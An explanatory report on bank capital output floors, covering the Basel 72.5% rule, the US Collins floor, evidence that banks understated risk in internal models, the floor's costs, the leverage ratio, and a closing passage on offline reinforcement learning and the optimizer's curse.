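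The United States chose a stricter rule. Section 171 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, known as the Collins amendment, uses the capital requirements for banks in general as a minimum for the largest banks. These banks currently calculate their capital ratios under both the general rules and their own models, and must use the lower ratio, according to the law firm Debevoise's analysis of the latest US proposals (2026). This corresponds to φ = 1, so a model can raise a bank's requirement above the general minimum but can't reduce it below that minimum.

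Debevoise reproduces the regulators' figures for the nine bank holding companies that the latest proposal covers. The banks' own models put credit risk at $4,890 billion of risk-weighted assets, 68% of the $7,235 billion under the US standardised approach. But the modelled total also includes $1,745 billion for operational risk, which the standardised total leaves out, so the overall totals are closer, at $7,362 billion from the models and $7,673 billion from the standardised approach. A floor at 72.5% of the standardised total would be $5,563 billion and would not bind on the group as a whole, whereas the Collins floor does.

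The current international rule dates from December 2017. The Committee had consulted on floors from 60% to 90% and settled on 72.5% after long negotiations between countries whose banks relied on models to very different degrees. The figure was a political compromise, and no calculation singled it out as the level at which the protection was worth its cost. The Committee planned to phase the floor in from 50% in 2022 to the full level in 2027, then delayed both dates by a year because of the pandemic.

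### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Nine years after the agreement, none of these four jurisdictions applies the 72.5% floor in full.

| | Floor in early December 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 55% | Due to reach 72.5% in 2030, but under review |
| United Kingdom | None yet | Starts in January 2027, reaching 72.5% in 2030 |
| Canada | 67.5% | Frozen since February 2025 |
| United States | 100% of the US standardised total (Collins floor) | Final vote due on a rule without internal models for credit or operational risk |

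OSFI froze the Canadian floor until further notice, and promised banks at least two years' warning before raising it again.

The US proposal, which regulators issued on 19 March 2026, would restrict the use of internal models instead of setting a Basel output floor under their results. *Regulatory Capital* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, the agency that supervises national banks, sets out the main changes. The largest banks would make one calculation instead of two and would no longer use internal models for credit or operational risk. They could still use models for market risk, the risk of losses on trading, with a standardised approach as a fallback. An output floor would therefore have much less effect, since regulators estimate that market risk makes up $546 billion of the $7,820 billion total under the new method, or 7%.

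The proposal still relies partly on banks' internal judgement. A bank no longer estimates an exact PD, but it still decides whether a borrower counts as investment grade, and a loan to a company gets a weight of 65% if the bank's own rating system classes the company that way. Debevoise points out that this lets regulators draw on the rating systems built for the old models without feeding them directly into the formula.

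The rule was not yet final in early December. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress that she expected a vote by the end of the year, according to a Reuters report of 1 December (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The Fed's board has scheduled that vote for 10 December, according to an investors' newsletter (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

The American decision has made the European one harder. The EU's floor began at 50% in 2025 and is due to rise each year until 2030, but the law also lowers the benchmark until the end of 2032. When a bank calculates the floor, it may give a loan to an unrated company a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% if its own model estimates the company's PD at 0.5% or less. Countries may also allow lower weights on mortgages with a record of small losses. The concession for companies weakens the floor without changing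 its headline percentage, because it makes the benchmark depend on the model it is meant to check. A PD estimate that is too low can therefore reduce both r̂ and b.

It also matters a great deal, because most European companies have no rating. In July 2026 the European Commission reviewed the rules in *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026) and noted that some countries outside the EU were removing the floor. Banks, supervisors and others had disagreed about the percentage, which risks the floor should cover, and whether it should apply to each subsidiary or only to the whole banking group. The Commission promised proposals on the floor and both concessions as part of a package due in the first quarter of 2027, but did not say what level it favours. It will also look at ways to end the reliance on outside ratings.

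Walker (2026) compares the options in *Rewriting the output floor* and reports that making the temporary relief permanent would cut requirements the most by 2033. France's supervisor wants permanent changes, while its Finnish and Dutch counterparts have resisted (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*). A senior French official argues that supervisors have already dealt with the unexplained differences between banks by reviewing and repairing their models (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). If so, one of OSFI's reasons for the floor is somewhat weaker. But a repaired model can still give low figures after a run of calm years, and supervisors would have to repeat the repairs as banks rebuild their models.

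### A floor in life insurance

American life insurers work under a floor of another design. It concerns reserves, the money an insurer sets aside for future claims on policies it has already sold. The rule, called VM-20, is in the *Valuation Manual* of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organisation of US state insurance regulators. An insurer calculates up to three figures:

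- The net premium reserve comes from a formula applied to each policy, with death rates, interest rates and other assumptions that the manual largely prescribes.
- The deterministic reserve comes from the insurer's own model of its future cash flows in a single prescribed economic scenario. The insurer uses assumptions based on its own experience, with a margin for caution.
- The stochastic reserve comes from running such a model through many scenarios for interest rates and share prices and averaging the worst 30% of the results.

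Leaving aside an adjustment for premiums not yet collected, the minimum reserve is

max(net premium reserve, deterministic reserve, stochastic reserve).

If the formula gives 100 and the models give 85 and 90, the insurer must reserve 100. If the worst scenarios then deteriorate and the stochastic reserve rises to 120, the insurer must reserve 120. Insurers can skip one or both modelled figures if they pass tests meant to show that the formula is enough for their policies.

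Here φ is 1, as in the Collins floor, but this does not necessarily make the floor stricter than one with φ at 0.725, because the floor also depends on the benchmark b. A benchmark of 72.5 with φ at 1 gives the same floor as a benchmark of 100 with φ at 0.725. Insurers had long complained that the older formulas required excessive reserves for some products, especially term insurance, and regulators designed the new formula to give lower figures for them.

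VM-20 also applies its floor to groups of policies, a level between the single policy and the total. The insurer calculates the minimum separately for term insurance, for universal life policies with certain guarantees, and for everything else, then adds the results. A cautious modelled reserve for term insurance therefore can't make up for a low one for the universal life policies.

Insurers also have different incentives from banks. An insurer gets no reward for learning that its policies are safer than the formula implies, whereas a bank under the Basel floor can use its models to get a total up to 27.5% lower than the standardised one.

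## Did banks understate risk in their models, and would a floor have caught it?

Banks have a motive to underestimate risk, but it is hard to show that they act on it, because a probability of default (PD) that proves too low may have been an honest mistake. The best evidence comes from Germany, where for a few years large banks estimated PDs both for loans where the estimate determined capital and for loans where it had no effect on capital.

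### The same company at two banks

Germany allowed internal models from 2007. Of the 1,603 banks studied in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), only 45 adopted them, but these included the largest. A bank moved its loans to the new system one portfolio (for example, all its loans to small firms) at a time. Supervisors first had to approve the portfolio's models, which the bank must already have used internally for at least three years. They could not inspect hundreds of models at once, so the process typically took about five years. Portfolios awaiting approval stayed on the standardised table. The banks reported PDs for these loans too, but those PDs did not affect capital.

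Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, for 2008 to 2012.

| | Loans where the PD set capital | Waiting loans |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks' estimated probabilities of default (PDs) were slightly too high on average for the waiting loans, whose PDs did not yet set capital. For loans whose PDs did set capital, the estimates were too low in all five years, including the recovery after 2009, when estimates based on past defaults should tend to be too high.

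These averages could differ because the portfolios contained different borrowers. The main test therefore uses companies that borrowed from at least two of the banks in the same year, with one loan in an approved portfolio and another in a portfolio still awaiting approval. Both banks were estimating the same company's probability of default (PD) within a year. The PD was 22% to 29% lower in the approved portfolios, where it was used to set capital requirements. The 22% figure also allows for some banks being more optimistic than others about all their borrowers.

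Capital falls proportionally less than PD because of the shape of the Basel formula. For the median PD of 0.38%, correcting the understatement would raise the requirement from 5.19% of an unsecured loan to between 5.85% and 6.09%, an increase of roughly 12.5% to 17.5%.

Supervisors held back the less developed models, and the approved ones were better at predicting which borrowers would default, so their estimated probabilities of default should have been more accurate. This is evidence against the worry that banks won approval first for the models that made their loans look safest.

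The gap between reported PDs and actual defaults was much larger than the gap between banks. Behn and colleagues estimate that the unsecured part of the approved portfolios, €1,003 billion, needed €45.6 billion of capital with the reported PDs and €80.3 billion with actual default rates. The difference is €34.7 billion, or 76%. Most of it, €24.4 billion, came from the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs. The banks put the average PD of these loans at 0.06%, but 0.53% of them defaulted.

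Some of that last gap would appear even if banks had not gamed their models, because sorting loans by estimated PD collects accidental underestimates in the lowest group. This is another example of the optimizer's curse. Gaming may therefore account for only part of the estimated €34.7 billion in missing capital.

### Did the banks know?

Interest rates suggest that the banks did understate risk. For the same company in the same year, the rate was one to two percentage points higher on loans for which the bank's PD set capital than on loans for which it did not. The banks reported lower risk to the supervisor on these loans, but a lender that sincerely believed a company was safer than its rivals thought would normally charge it a lower rate. This evidence is thinner than the evidence on PDs because the register does not record interest rates. Behn and colleagues had to infer them from repayments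 and company accounts, and could make this comparison for only 1,677 observations.

The interest rates also count against the innocent explanation that borrowers end up at the bank with the most optimistic model. If that were the reason, the bank should have won the loan by charging less. Behn and colleagues accept that some of this sorting may still have happened.

Another possibility is that loan officers knew the true risk and priced it, but had to use a rigid model that the supervisor had approved. In that case, more freedom in modeling should have made the estimates more accurate. But banks that estimated LGD and the amount owed at default as well as PDs tended to have lower risk weights and higher losses than banks that estimated only PDs, although Behn and colleagues had too little data to confirm this in their stricter tests.

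Banks understated risk mainly on new loans. In the approved portfolios, PDs fell short of actual default rates by more for loans granted in the year after the 2007 reform than for loans granted in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and one point in 2010. Loans in portfolios still waiting for approval showed no such difference. When a bank reassessed an existing customer after the switch, the customer's PD did not change significantly.

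This makes sense if banks wanted to avoid attention. They could not alter an approved model without permission, and a sudden drop in the PDs of old customers would have looked suspicious. A new customer has no earlier PD at the bank to compare with. Some inputs, such as how well the company is managed, are also matters of judgement, and a loan officer can leave out a bad impression. Behn and colleagues prefer the interpretation that banks used the discretion the rules gave them, which would still be gaming, and do not accuse them of outright fraud.

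### Banks that are short of capital

If banks understate risk to save capital, those with little capital to spare should do it more. In the German data, banks with lower capital ratios did assign lower default probabilities to the same company in the same year.

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) found the same pattern in US syndicated loans, which several banks fund together. Fifteen banks reported their PDs for these loans to regulators between 2010 and 2013. For each loan and quarter, Plosser and Santos measured how far each bank's PD was from the median. The lowest bank's PDs averaged 25% below the median, and the highest bank's averaged 69% above.

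Banks with less capital tended to report lower PDs. On average, a capital ratio one percentage point lower went with a PD 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap in PDs between banks with low and high capital was as large as one percentage point, which could change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by 33%. The relationship also held within individual banks over time, so lasting differences between banks don't fully explain it. It was stronger for private companies, where there is less public information to check a bank's estimate against.

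Plosser and Santos compare banks' PDs with one another, not with actual defaults, so the low PDs could be right and the others too cautious. Banks' estimates also often differ without any clear pattern. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found large differences among nine US banks, but only a few of the banks set PDs systematically higher or lower than the rest.

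The two studies disagree about which loans' risk banks understate most. In Germany it was the safest loans, and Behn and colleagues point out that a small cut in a low PD saves a lot of capital. In the US it was the riskier loans, and Plosser and Santos point out that a high PD needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. Both explanations rely on the same curve in the Basel formula. Since that reasoning can fit either result, it is not strong evidence that banks understated risk to save capital. The link with banks' own capital is more convincing evidence.

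Trading offers a quicker test, because losses show up within days. Banks report a value-at-risk figure, the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counts how often losses at large American, Canadian and European banks exceeded this figure between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 breaches a quarter. The average over 497 bank-quarters was close to that, at 0.54, but the rate was 0.09 before the crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards.

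When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more breaches during that quarter, after allowing for the bank's usual record and for shocks that hit every bank. But a bank with a poor model might have lost equity in the crisis and kept having breaches without intending to mislead. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules. A bank with up to four breaches in the past year faces no penalty. A fifth brings closer scrutiny and usually a higher capital charge, so the bank then has less to lose from further breaches. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. A model is unlikely to get so much worse between the fourth breach and the fifth, but the incentive to avoid breaches falls abruptly.

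They also found a likely way banks understated their risk. Value-at-risk should rise after markets become more volatile, but it rose less at banks that were short of equity.

### What a 72.5% floor would have caught

None of these researchers tested an output floor, but the German figures allow a rough calculation. Almost none of the companies had an outside credit rating, so the standardised weight on unsecured loans was 100%. The benchmark is then 8% of the €1,003 billion, or €80.2 billion, which happens to be almost exactly the capital that the actual default rates implied.

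With φ at 0.725, the floor is €58.2 billion. It adds €12.6 billion to the modelled requirement and leaves a shortfall of €22.1 billion. So even with a nearly perfect benchmark, the floor supplies only just over a third of the missing capital.

That calculation also overstates the floor's effect, because it applies the floor to the unsecured loans alone rather than to the bank's total. The average modelled weight on all loans in the approved portfolios was 49%, and the average standardised weight on the waiting loans was 61.6%. If the approved loans had the same standardised average, the modelled total would have been 80% of the benchmark, and the floor would not have been binding.

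The EU's temporary concession, a 65% weight for unrated companies whose modelled PD is 0.5% or less, would have made even the stricter version of the floor ineffective. In Germany, €727 billion of the unsecured loans had reported PDs below 0.4%. Applying the lower weight to them reduces the benchmark to €59.9 billion and the floor to €43.4 billion, which is less than the €45.6 billion already required under the models. Yet these companies defaulted at average rates above 0.5%, so accurate PDs would have disqualified many of them from the lower weight. The understated PDs would therefore have lowered the floor enough to stop it from binding.

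The floor often misses smaller understatements even without any concession. Suppose a bank's total would be 90% of the standardised total if its models didn't understate risk, and that this is 17.5% above the total it reports, the upper German estimate. The bank then reports 76.6%, which is above the 72.5% floor, so the floor has no effect. If the total without understatement is 75%, the bank reports 63.8% and the floor raises this to 72.5%, cutting the shortfall from 11.2 percentage points to 2.5. The floor is therefore most effective at banks whose assets really are much safer than the table implies, and banks with riskier assets have more room to understate risk before it applies.

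The American evidence is similar. In an example from Plosser and Santos, lowering a loan's estimated probability of default from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces its risk weight from 90% to 75%. For an unrated company with a standardised weight of 100%, that is still above the 72.5% floor.

No such calculation is possible for trading, because the number of breaches does not show how much too low the value-at-risk estimates were. But a standardised charge at least has the advantage of not shrinking when a bank runs short of equity.

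### Have supervisors repaired the models?

The German data end in 2012, before the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014. The ECB then began a targeted review of internal models (TRIM), and supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019. The ECB's *Taming internal models* (2021) reports more than 5,000 findings, about a third of which had a material effect on capital, governance or risk management. In almost every investigation of credit models, the ECB found serious weaknesses in the estimates of LGD, to which the risk weight is proportional.

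The review increased risk-weighted assets under the investigated models by 12%, or about €275 billion, according to the ECB (2021). It lowered the banks' core capital ratios by about 70 basis points on average. Where an estimate looked too low or too uncertain, the ECB usually imposed a small floor of its own by making the bank multiply the estimate by a set factor or keep it above a set minimum until the bank had repaired the model.

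The French case for loosening the floor is based on this work. Alexander reported on 1 December 2026 that the deputy at the ACPR, France's bank supervisor, cited TRIM among the repairs that had already dealt with variation between banks. In a speech in May, the ACPR (2026) had welcomed the transition period that softens the floor's impact. The French Banking Federation's *Restoring Banking Competitiveness to Increase the EU's Financing Capacity* (2026) goes further and calls for the transitional arrangements to become permanent, because the floor raises requirements even for low-risk loans. These arrangements include the 65% weight that would have disabled the floor in the German example.

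TRIM shows that determined inspectors can find and correct understated risk, and the German study can't show that today's models still understate it. But the French argument is about variation between banks, and models that all understated risk by the same amount would show no such variation. The German banks' models had also passed inspection. They understated risk afterwards, on new loans, probably through judgements about borrowers that an examination of the model could easily miss. Supervisors also did not see the interest rates that revealed the understatement, and they checked one model at a time, often with too few defaults to prove that it was biased. Behn and colleagues doubt that the problem would disappear even if supervisors supplied the models, since banks would adapt to those too.

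The resistance Wilkes reports from Finnish and Dutch supervisors has a precedent. Andrea Enria, who chaired the ECB's supervisory board when it published the TRIM results, praised the review for making models reliable. GlobalCapital's *Enria warns EU lawmakers against ‘creative approaches’ to Basel III* reports that he nevertheless opposed an earlier plan to apply the floor only to the international minimum requirements and not to the EU's additional ones.

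Better models also make the floor less of a burden. If repairs raise a bank's total above 72.5% of the standardised one, the floor has no effect on that bank. Loosening the floor helps only banks whose totals are still below that level after the repairs. Some of these banks have unusually safe loans and others may still be understating their risk, and regulators can't tell them apart from the totals alone.

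## What does the bank output floor cost, and where does the risk go?

A binding output floor raises a bank's total capital requirement but lowers the capital charge on some of its assets. Acosta-Smith and colleagues show how in a Bank of England paper of September 2026, using the example of a bank with two assets. The bank has £500 of the first asset, with a modelled risk weight of 35% and a standardised weight of 65%, and £750 of the second, with weights of 32% and 38%. The gap between the two weights is therefore 30 percentage points for the first asset and 6 for the second. The bank needs capital equal to 9% of its risk-weighted assets.

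| | Wide-gap asset | Narrow-gap asset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital under the bank's models | £15.8 | £21.6 | £37.4 |
| Capital under the binding floor | £21.2 | £18.6 | £39.8 |

The modelled total is 68% of the standardised total, so the floor binds and the bank needs £2.4 more. Each extra pound of an asset then counts at 72.5% of its standardised weight, as at Royal Bank of Canada. The charge rises by about a third for the wide-gap asset, whose modelled weight was 54% of its standardised weight, and falls by 14% for the narrow-gap asset, whose modelled weight was 84% of its standardised weight.

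This gives the bank a reason to change what it owns. If it replaces £100 of the wide-gap asset with £100 of the other, it saves £0.27 of capital under its models but £1.76 under the binding floor. After it has swapped about £164, the two requirements are equal. The bank then needs £36.9 of capital, less than it needed before there was a floor.

If the models are right about both assets, the swap does no harm, because they give £36.9 for the new mix. But the model and the table can also agree because both are too low, as they were for book C in the earlier example. In that case, the bank has moved towards loans for which both measures set too little capital.

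The incentive arises because the gap between modelled and standardised weights varies across assets. If every asset's modelled weight were 68% of its standardised weight, the floor would raise all the charges by about 7% and leave their proportions unchanged.

### Booms, mortgages and loans to firms

Acosta-Smith and colleagues also added the floor to a model of the whole British economy, estimated on data from 1991 to 2019. Banks in the model lend to households and firms, and they incur a cost whenever their capital ratio differs from the required one. Modelled risk weights fall when the economy grows and rise when it shrinks, while standardised weights stay fixed.

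In normal times, mortgages have a modelled weight of 16% and a standardised weight of 30%. For loans to firms, the weights are 57% and 70%. About 30% of the banks' lending goes to households and 70% to firms, so their modelled total is 77% of the standardised one. That is above the floor, so the floor has no effect until growth pushes the modelled weights down. It binds mostly in expansions and recoveries.

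The floor does smooth the cycle. When the shocks are to productivity, it cuts the volatility of risk-weighted assets by 20% and that of credit relative to GDP by 12%. When the shocks are to how much firms can borrow against their assets, the reductions are 22% and 10%. Pop and Pop, who followed their fictional loans over a full business cycle, also found that output floors counteract the cycle.

Mortgages are the wide-gap asset here, so in a boom the floor also slows mortgage lending and speeds up lending to firms. Firms in the model use their loans to invest, so the floor makes a productivity boom larger and raises GDP volatility by about 17%. With the borrowing shocks, the floor lowers GDP volatility by about 13%.

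The model has two limitations as a guide for regulators. Acosta-Smith and colleagues had too little data to estimate how strongly British risk weights respond to growth, so they took those numbers from earlier research. The smoothing depends on them, since a floor has little to smooth if modelled weights barely move. The model also leaves out defaults, so it can show banks moving from loans that their own models weight at 16% to loans weighted at 57%, but not whether more of the banks then fail.

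Whether the floor binds also depends on the bank's mix of loans. A bank with 70% of its lending in mortgages and 30% in loans to firms would have a modelled total of only 67% of the standardised one, so the floor would bind even in normal times. For that bank, the floor would act more like a permanent surcharge on mortgages than a restraint on booms.

### How many banks does the floor bind?

The European Commission cites the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, for the claim that the output floor or the leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, will constrain nearly 80% of EU banks once the rules apply in full. It also cites more recent research by the ECB's supervisors, who think the output floor may constrain about 20 of the 112 banks they supervise directly, or about 18%.

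The Commission does not explain the difference, but part of it clearly arises because the EBA figure covers two constraints and the ECB figure only one. The samples also differ. The EBA's *Basel III monitoring exercise results* (2024) cover 152 banks, 92 of them smaller or mainly domestic, with data from the end of 2023.

Even so, the EBA's 80% looks high. The floor cannot bind at a bank that has no internal models, because its total already comes from the standardised approach. About two-thirds of the banks that the ECB supervises directly use internal models, according to *Understanding the banking sector capital framework in the European Union* (Dzezulskis, Libertucci and McPhilemy), and smaller banks mostly do not. Even if the floor bound at all of those two-thirds, the leverage ratio would have to bind at another 13% of banks to reach 80%. But ING's *Bank Pulse* reports an earlier EBA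 estimate that the full reform would cut the number of banks bound by the leverage ratio from 32 to 15. An older Basel Committee estimate, reported in Risk.net's *Revised Basel output floor to bind 41% of European banks*, is also well below 80%. The EBA figure is therefore a poor guide to how many banks the output floor itself will bind.

The extra capital required is a better measure of the floor's cost than the number of banks affected. The EBA expects the whole reform to raise minimum Tier 1 capital (common equity plus some similar instruments) by 7.8% in 2033, and attributes 5.7 percentage points of that to the floor. It expects the floor to add 8.6 points at banks of global importance and 2.0 points at the smaller banks.

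Using later data on the banks under direct ECB supervision, Dzezulskis and colleagues estimate the reform's total effect at 2.6% in 2030 and 5.0% in 2033, after the EU's temporary concessions expire. Almost a third of these banks would need less capital than under the old rules, mainly because other parts of the reform reduce their measured credit risk. These estimates assume that banks do not adjust. A bank that makes swaps like the one in the two-asset example would face a smaller increase.

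Banks could meet almost all of the extra requirement with capital they already hold, though this would leave them less room above the minimum. Across its 152 banks, the EBA found a Tier 1 shortfall of only €0.8 billion. The EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test results* show that the full rules would lower the banks' combined core capital ratio by 129 basis points, mainly because of the floor. The ratio would still be above 11% in the test's severe downturn. In that downturn, the floor alone would lower ratios by 70 basis points on average, according to another Risk.net report, *Full output floor would cut average CET1 ratio by 70bp*.

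### What borrowers pay

*Differentiated deleveraging* (Bun and Cuijpers, 2026), from the Dutch central bank, gives the best recent estimate of how capital requirements affect loan rates. It compares capital requirements and lending at 94 large European banks between 2014 and 2025, with interest rate data up to 2023. When a bank's requirement was one percentage point higher, its rates on new loans were about 9 basis points higher. Rates on existing loans showed no clear change. Earlier studies it cites put the effect at 3 to 20 basis points.

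Those estimates concern the required ratio, whereas the floor raises the risk-weighted assets that the ratio applies to. The average requirement in the Dutch sample was 9.8%. If the floor raises required capital by 5.7%, that is roughly equivalent to raising the ratio by 0.56 percentage points. At 9 basis points per percentage point, a new loan would cost about 5 basis points more, or about €100 a year on €200,000.

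That is an average, and the floor raises the cost of some loans while lowering the cost of others. Suppose owners' money costs a bank eight percentage points a year more than borrowed money. In the two-asset example, the binding floor adds £1.09 of capital per £100 of the wide-gap asset, which costs about 9 basis points a year. It saves about 3 basis points on the narrow-gap asset. A study of average rates could miss most of these differences.

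Bun and Cuijpers found no separate effect of capital requirements on the amount banks lent, probably because banks had capital to spare. The banks' average capital ratio was 17.7%, nearly eight percentage points above the requirement, and most increases in requirements just reduced that surplus.

*The impact of capital requirements on bank capital* (Albertazzi, Ponte Marques and colleagues, 2025) provides firmer evidence of cause and effect. Euro-area authorities impose extra buffers on nationally important banks, based partly on whether a bank's importance score crosses a threshold. The paper compares banks just above and just below the threshold, which should otherwise be similar. It finds that banks offset about half of a higher requirement by cutting their voluntary buffers. Banks with weaker balance sheets, particularly those with more bad loans, offset more.

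So headroom makes a higher requirement cheap to meet but also less protective. If the floor works like these buffers, each extra €10 of required capital raises actual capital by only about €5, and by less at the weaker banks, where extra capital matters most.

Bun and Cuijpers date each requirement from when it took effect, but they warn that banks may respond earlier, when they first hear of it. Banks have known about the output floor since 2017, so some may have raised capital or changed their lending years before a study using this method would look for a response.

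The floor's effect on lending also depends on the state of the economy. Dzezulskis and colleagues review research which found that higher capital requirements reduce lending less when banks are profitable. A floor that binds mainly in booms, as in the British model, therefore binds when it reduces lending least. A mortgage lender for which the floor always binds doesn't have that advantage.

Some of the risk may also move from banks to lenders that the floor doesn't cover. The Commission worries that excessive requirements could shift lending to less regulated lenders, such as private credit funds, and make the financial system less safe. It cites ECB estimates that non-banks' share of credit to companies grew from about 15% around the 2008 crisis to about 30% in 2021. The floor can't have caused that rise, because the EU introduced it only in 2025, but the rise shows that many companies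 can borrow elsewhere. The British model leaves out these non-bank lenders.

### The leverage ratio

The leverage ratio is an even cruder floor because it is based only on the bank's size. Under the Basel rules, a bank's Tier 1 capital must be at least 3% of its total exposures, which are roughly its assets plus certain commitments.

The British risk weights show how each rule treats the two kinds of loan. The table assumes a requirement of 9% of risk-weighted assets and ignores differences between types of capital.

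| Capital for an extra £100 of lending | Mortgage | Loan to a firm |
|---|---|---|
| Models set the requirement | £1.44 | £5.13 |
| Output floor binds | £1.96 | £4.57 |
| Leverage ratio binds | £3.00 | £3.00 |

A loan to a firm needs 3.6 times as much capital as a mortgage under the models and 2.3 times as much under the output floor. Under the leverage ratio, both need the same amount, which creates the incentive for riskier lending discussed earlier.

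A bank can use up the extra protection from the leverage ratio by taking more risk, but the risk-based rule limits how far it can go. Suppose a bank's only assets are £1,000 of mortgages. Its models require £14.40 of capital, but the leverage ratio requires £30. The bank can replace £423 of the mortgages with loans to firms before its models also require £30. Its measured risk has then roughly doubled, but its capital is also about double what the models first required. Any further risk needs more capital.

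Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang make this argument formally in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (2017). In their model, a binding leverage ratio leads a bank to take more risk, but its added capacity to absorb losses outweighs the extra risk. In their data on EU banks, those with low leverage ratios took more risk, but the requirement still lowered the estimated probability that highly leveraged banks would get into distress.

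The argument depends on the risk-based rule being reasonably accurate, because that rule limits the swap. Suppose loans to firms really need £8 of capital per £100 and the models give £5.13. Before the swap, the bank had £30 of capital against a true need of £14.40. After the swap, it has £30 against a true need of about £42. The leverage ratio has then drawn the bank towards the loans whose risk its model understates.

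Other research is divided on how useful the leverage ratio is. Acosta-Smith and colleagues (2026) cite Gambacorta and Karmakar, who found that adding it to risk-based requirements makes the banking system more stable. They also cite Hodbod, Huber and Vasilev, who found that varying the risk weights of different sectors against the cycle stabilizes credit better than a leverage ratio does. Neither study settles how the leverage ratio and the output floor interact, and Acosta-Smith and colleagues leave that question for future research. In the EBA's figures, the leverage ratio matters less at some banks because the reform raises risk-based requirements, which lowers the reform's total cost by one percentage point.

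American regulators loosened their leverage ratio to address the opposite problem, that it discourages banks from holding very safe assets. US government bonds have a risk weight of zero, so they need no capital under the risk-based rule. But when the leverage rule was binding, the largest US banking groups needed $5 of capital for every $100 of these bonds, because regulators had added two percentage points to the 3% minimum. In November 2025 the regulators replaced those two points with half of each group's surcharge for systemic importance. A group with a 2% surcharge now needs $4 instead of $5. The regulators wanted the rule to be a backstop that seldom binds, so that banks would be more willing to hold and trade government bonds. The change also leaves banks with a thinner cushion if the risk weights turn out to be wrong.

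### Loans that rarely default

European banks' main complaint about the output floor is that its standardised risk weights are wrong for their safest lending. The Commission records the argument that the Basel Committee calibrated these weights on US data alone, although European banks have different products and customers. US banks also pass many of their mortgages to government-sponsored enterprises, while European banks tend to keep theirs. Presenting the covered-bond market's view, pfandbrief.market's *EU implementation of Basel III reform completed* predicts that the floor will hit lenders with many low-risk home loans especially hard.

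The Commission's other examples include leasing, trade finance, and loans for aircraft, ships, railways and infrastructure. Defaults are rare in these businesses, and when they happen, legal protections can help the lender recover its money. A table based only on loan type misses much of this, so the bank has less reason to make safe loans of that type or to build a good model of them. The Commission makes a similar complaint about trading: because the floor applies to all risks together, it discourages banks from developing models of market risk that would help them manage it.

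Dzezulskis and colleagues, writing for the ECB but in their own names, come closest to a supervisors' reply. They point out that the floor mostly raises requirements at the banks that have gained the most from their models. In 2025 the average risk weight on real estate loans was 13% under internal models and 48% under the standardised approach. For loans to companies, the averages were 43% and 83%. These averages come from different loans, so they don't show that the models' risk weights are too low, but they show how much depends on getting the models right.

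They also argue that lowering the table's weights for favoured types of lending can leave some risks with too little capital, because lower weights do not make the loans safer. They doubt that the EU's rules put Europe's largest banks at a disadvantage. Under the US rules in force at the end of 2025, those banks would have needed more capital than under the EU's, while medium-sized EU banks would have needed less. That comparison will soon be out of date if the United States adopts its new proposal.

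Another weakness in the banks' argument is that loans that rarely default give a model very little to learn from. Suppose a bank has 1,000 independent loans, each with a 0.1% chance of default in a year. The chance of a year without any defaults is 37%. If the true probability of default is twice as high, the chance is still 14%. A year without defaults is therefore weak evidence for the lower figure, and even several such years can mislead because real defaults cluster in bad years. In the German data, the reported default probabilities fell furthest short for the loans where they were lowest. The floor costs banks the most on low-default lending, where a model's low estimates are also hardest to check.

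A better table could ease the conflict. One candidate is the finer benchmark that reduced the floor's effect in the study by Pop and Pop. The bank in that study can save capital by rearranging its rating grades because the Basel formula is curved. Take two equal groups of mortgages with default probabilities of 0.5% and 1.5% and a loss given default of 20%. In separate grades, their risk weights are 15.6% and 32.6%, an average of 24.1%. In a single grade with a default probability of 1%, the risk weight is 25.1%. The bank needs about 4% less capital if it separates the groups, although the borrowers are the same.

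Finer grades can of course be more accurate, so they are not always a sign of gaming.

The Basel table uses ratings from outside agencies, while Pop and Pop's finer benchmark is modeled on the systems some national central banks use to assess companies' credit.

This is a more promising way to deal with unrated companies than the EU's temporary concession, because a central bank's grades do not depend on the lending bank's own estimates. If the finer table also makes the gaps between model and benchmark more even across loan types, the bank gains less by swapping one kind of loan for another. It is still unknown whether real banks would behave that way, because the portfolio was fictional and the central banks' grades have not been tested under pressure from lenders whose capital depends on them.

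## How can a policy learned from past data be kept from doing worse than the one it replaces?

A capital floor changes the cost of a bank's decisions, but the bank still makes them. When a learned model makes the decisions, the comparable safeguard is a limit on how much worse the model may perform than the policy it replaces.

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from a fixed set of records, without trying out any actions. People use it where trials are slow or dangerous, as in medicine or crop management. The records usually come from the baseline policy already in use, so they contain very few examples of actions that policy rarely takes.

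### Why rarely tried actions look good

Suppose the lender has records of 100 borrowers who missed a payment. Its staff waited in 60 cases, restructured the loan in 37 and sold the debt to a collector in 3.

| | Wait | Restructure | Sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases on record | 60 | 37 | 3 |
| Average recovered per £100, on record | £50 | £60 | £90 |
| True average | £50 | £60 | £40 |

The buyers in the three sales happened to be keen. An unconstrained learner would now sell every such debt. Its estimated recovery would be £90, but it would actually recover £40, less than the £53.40 recovered by the old policy, which mixes all three actions.

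Picking the action with the highest average brings back the optimizer's curse. It is worse here because the actions with the fewest records have the noisiest averages, so they are the most likely to rank highest by luck. A program that could keep experimenting would soon correct this error, though only after some bad sales, but an offline learner can't run new trials to correct it.

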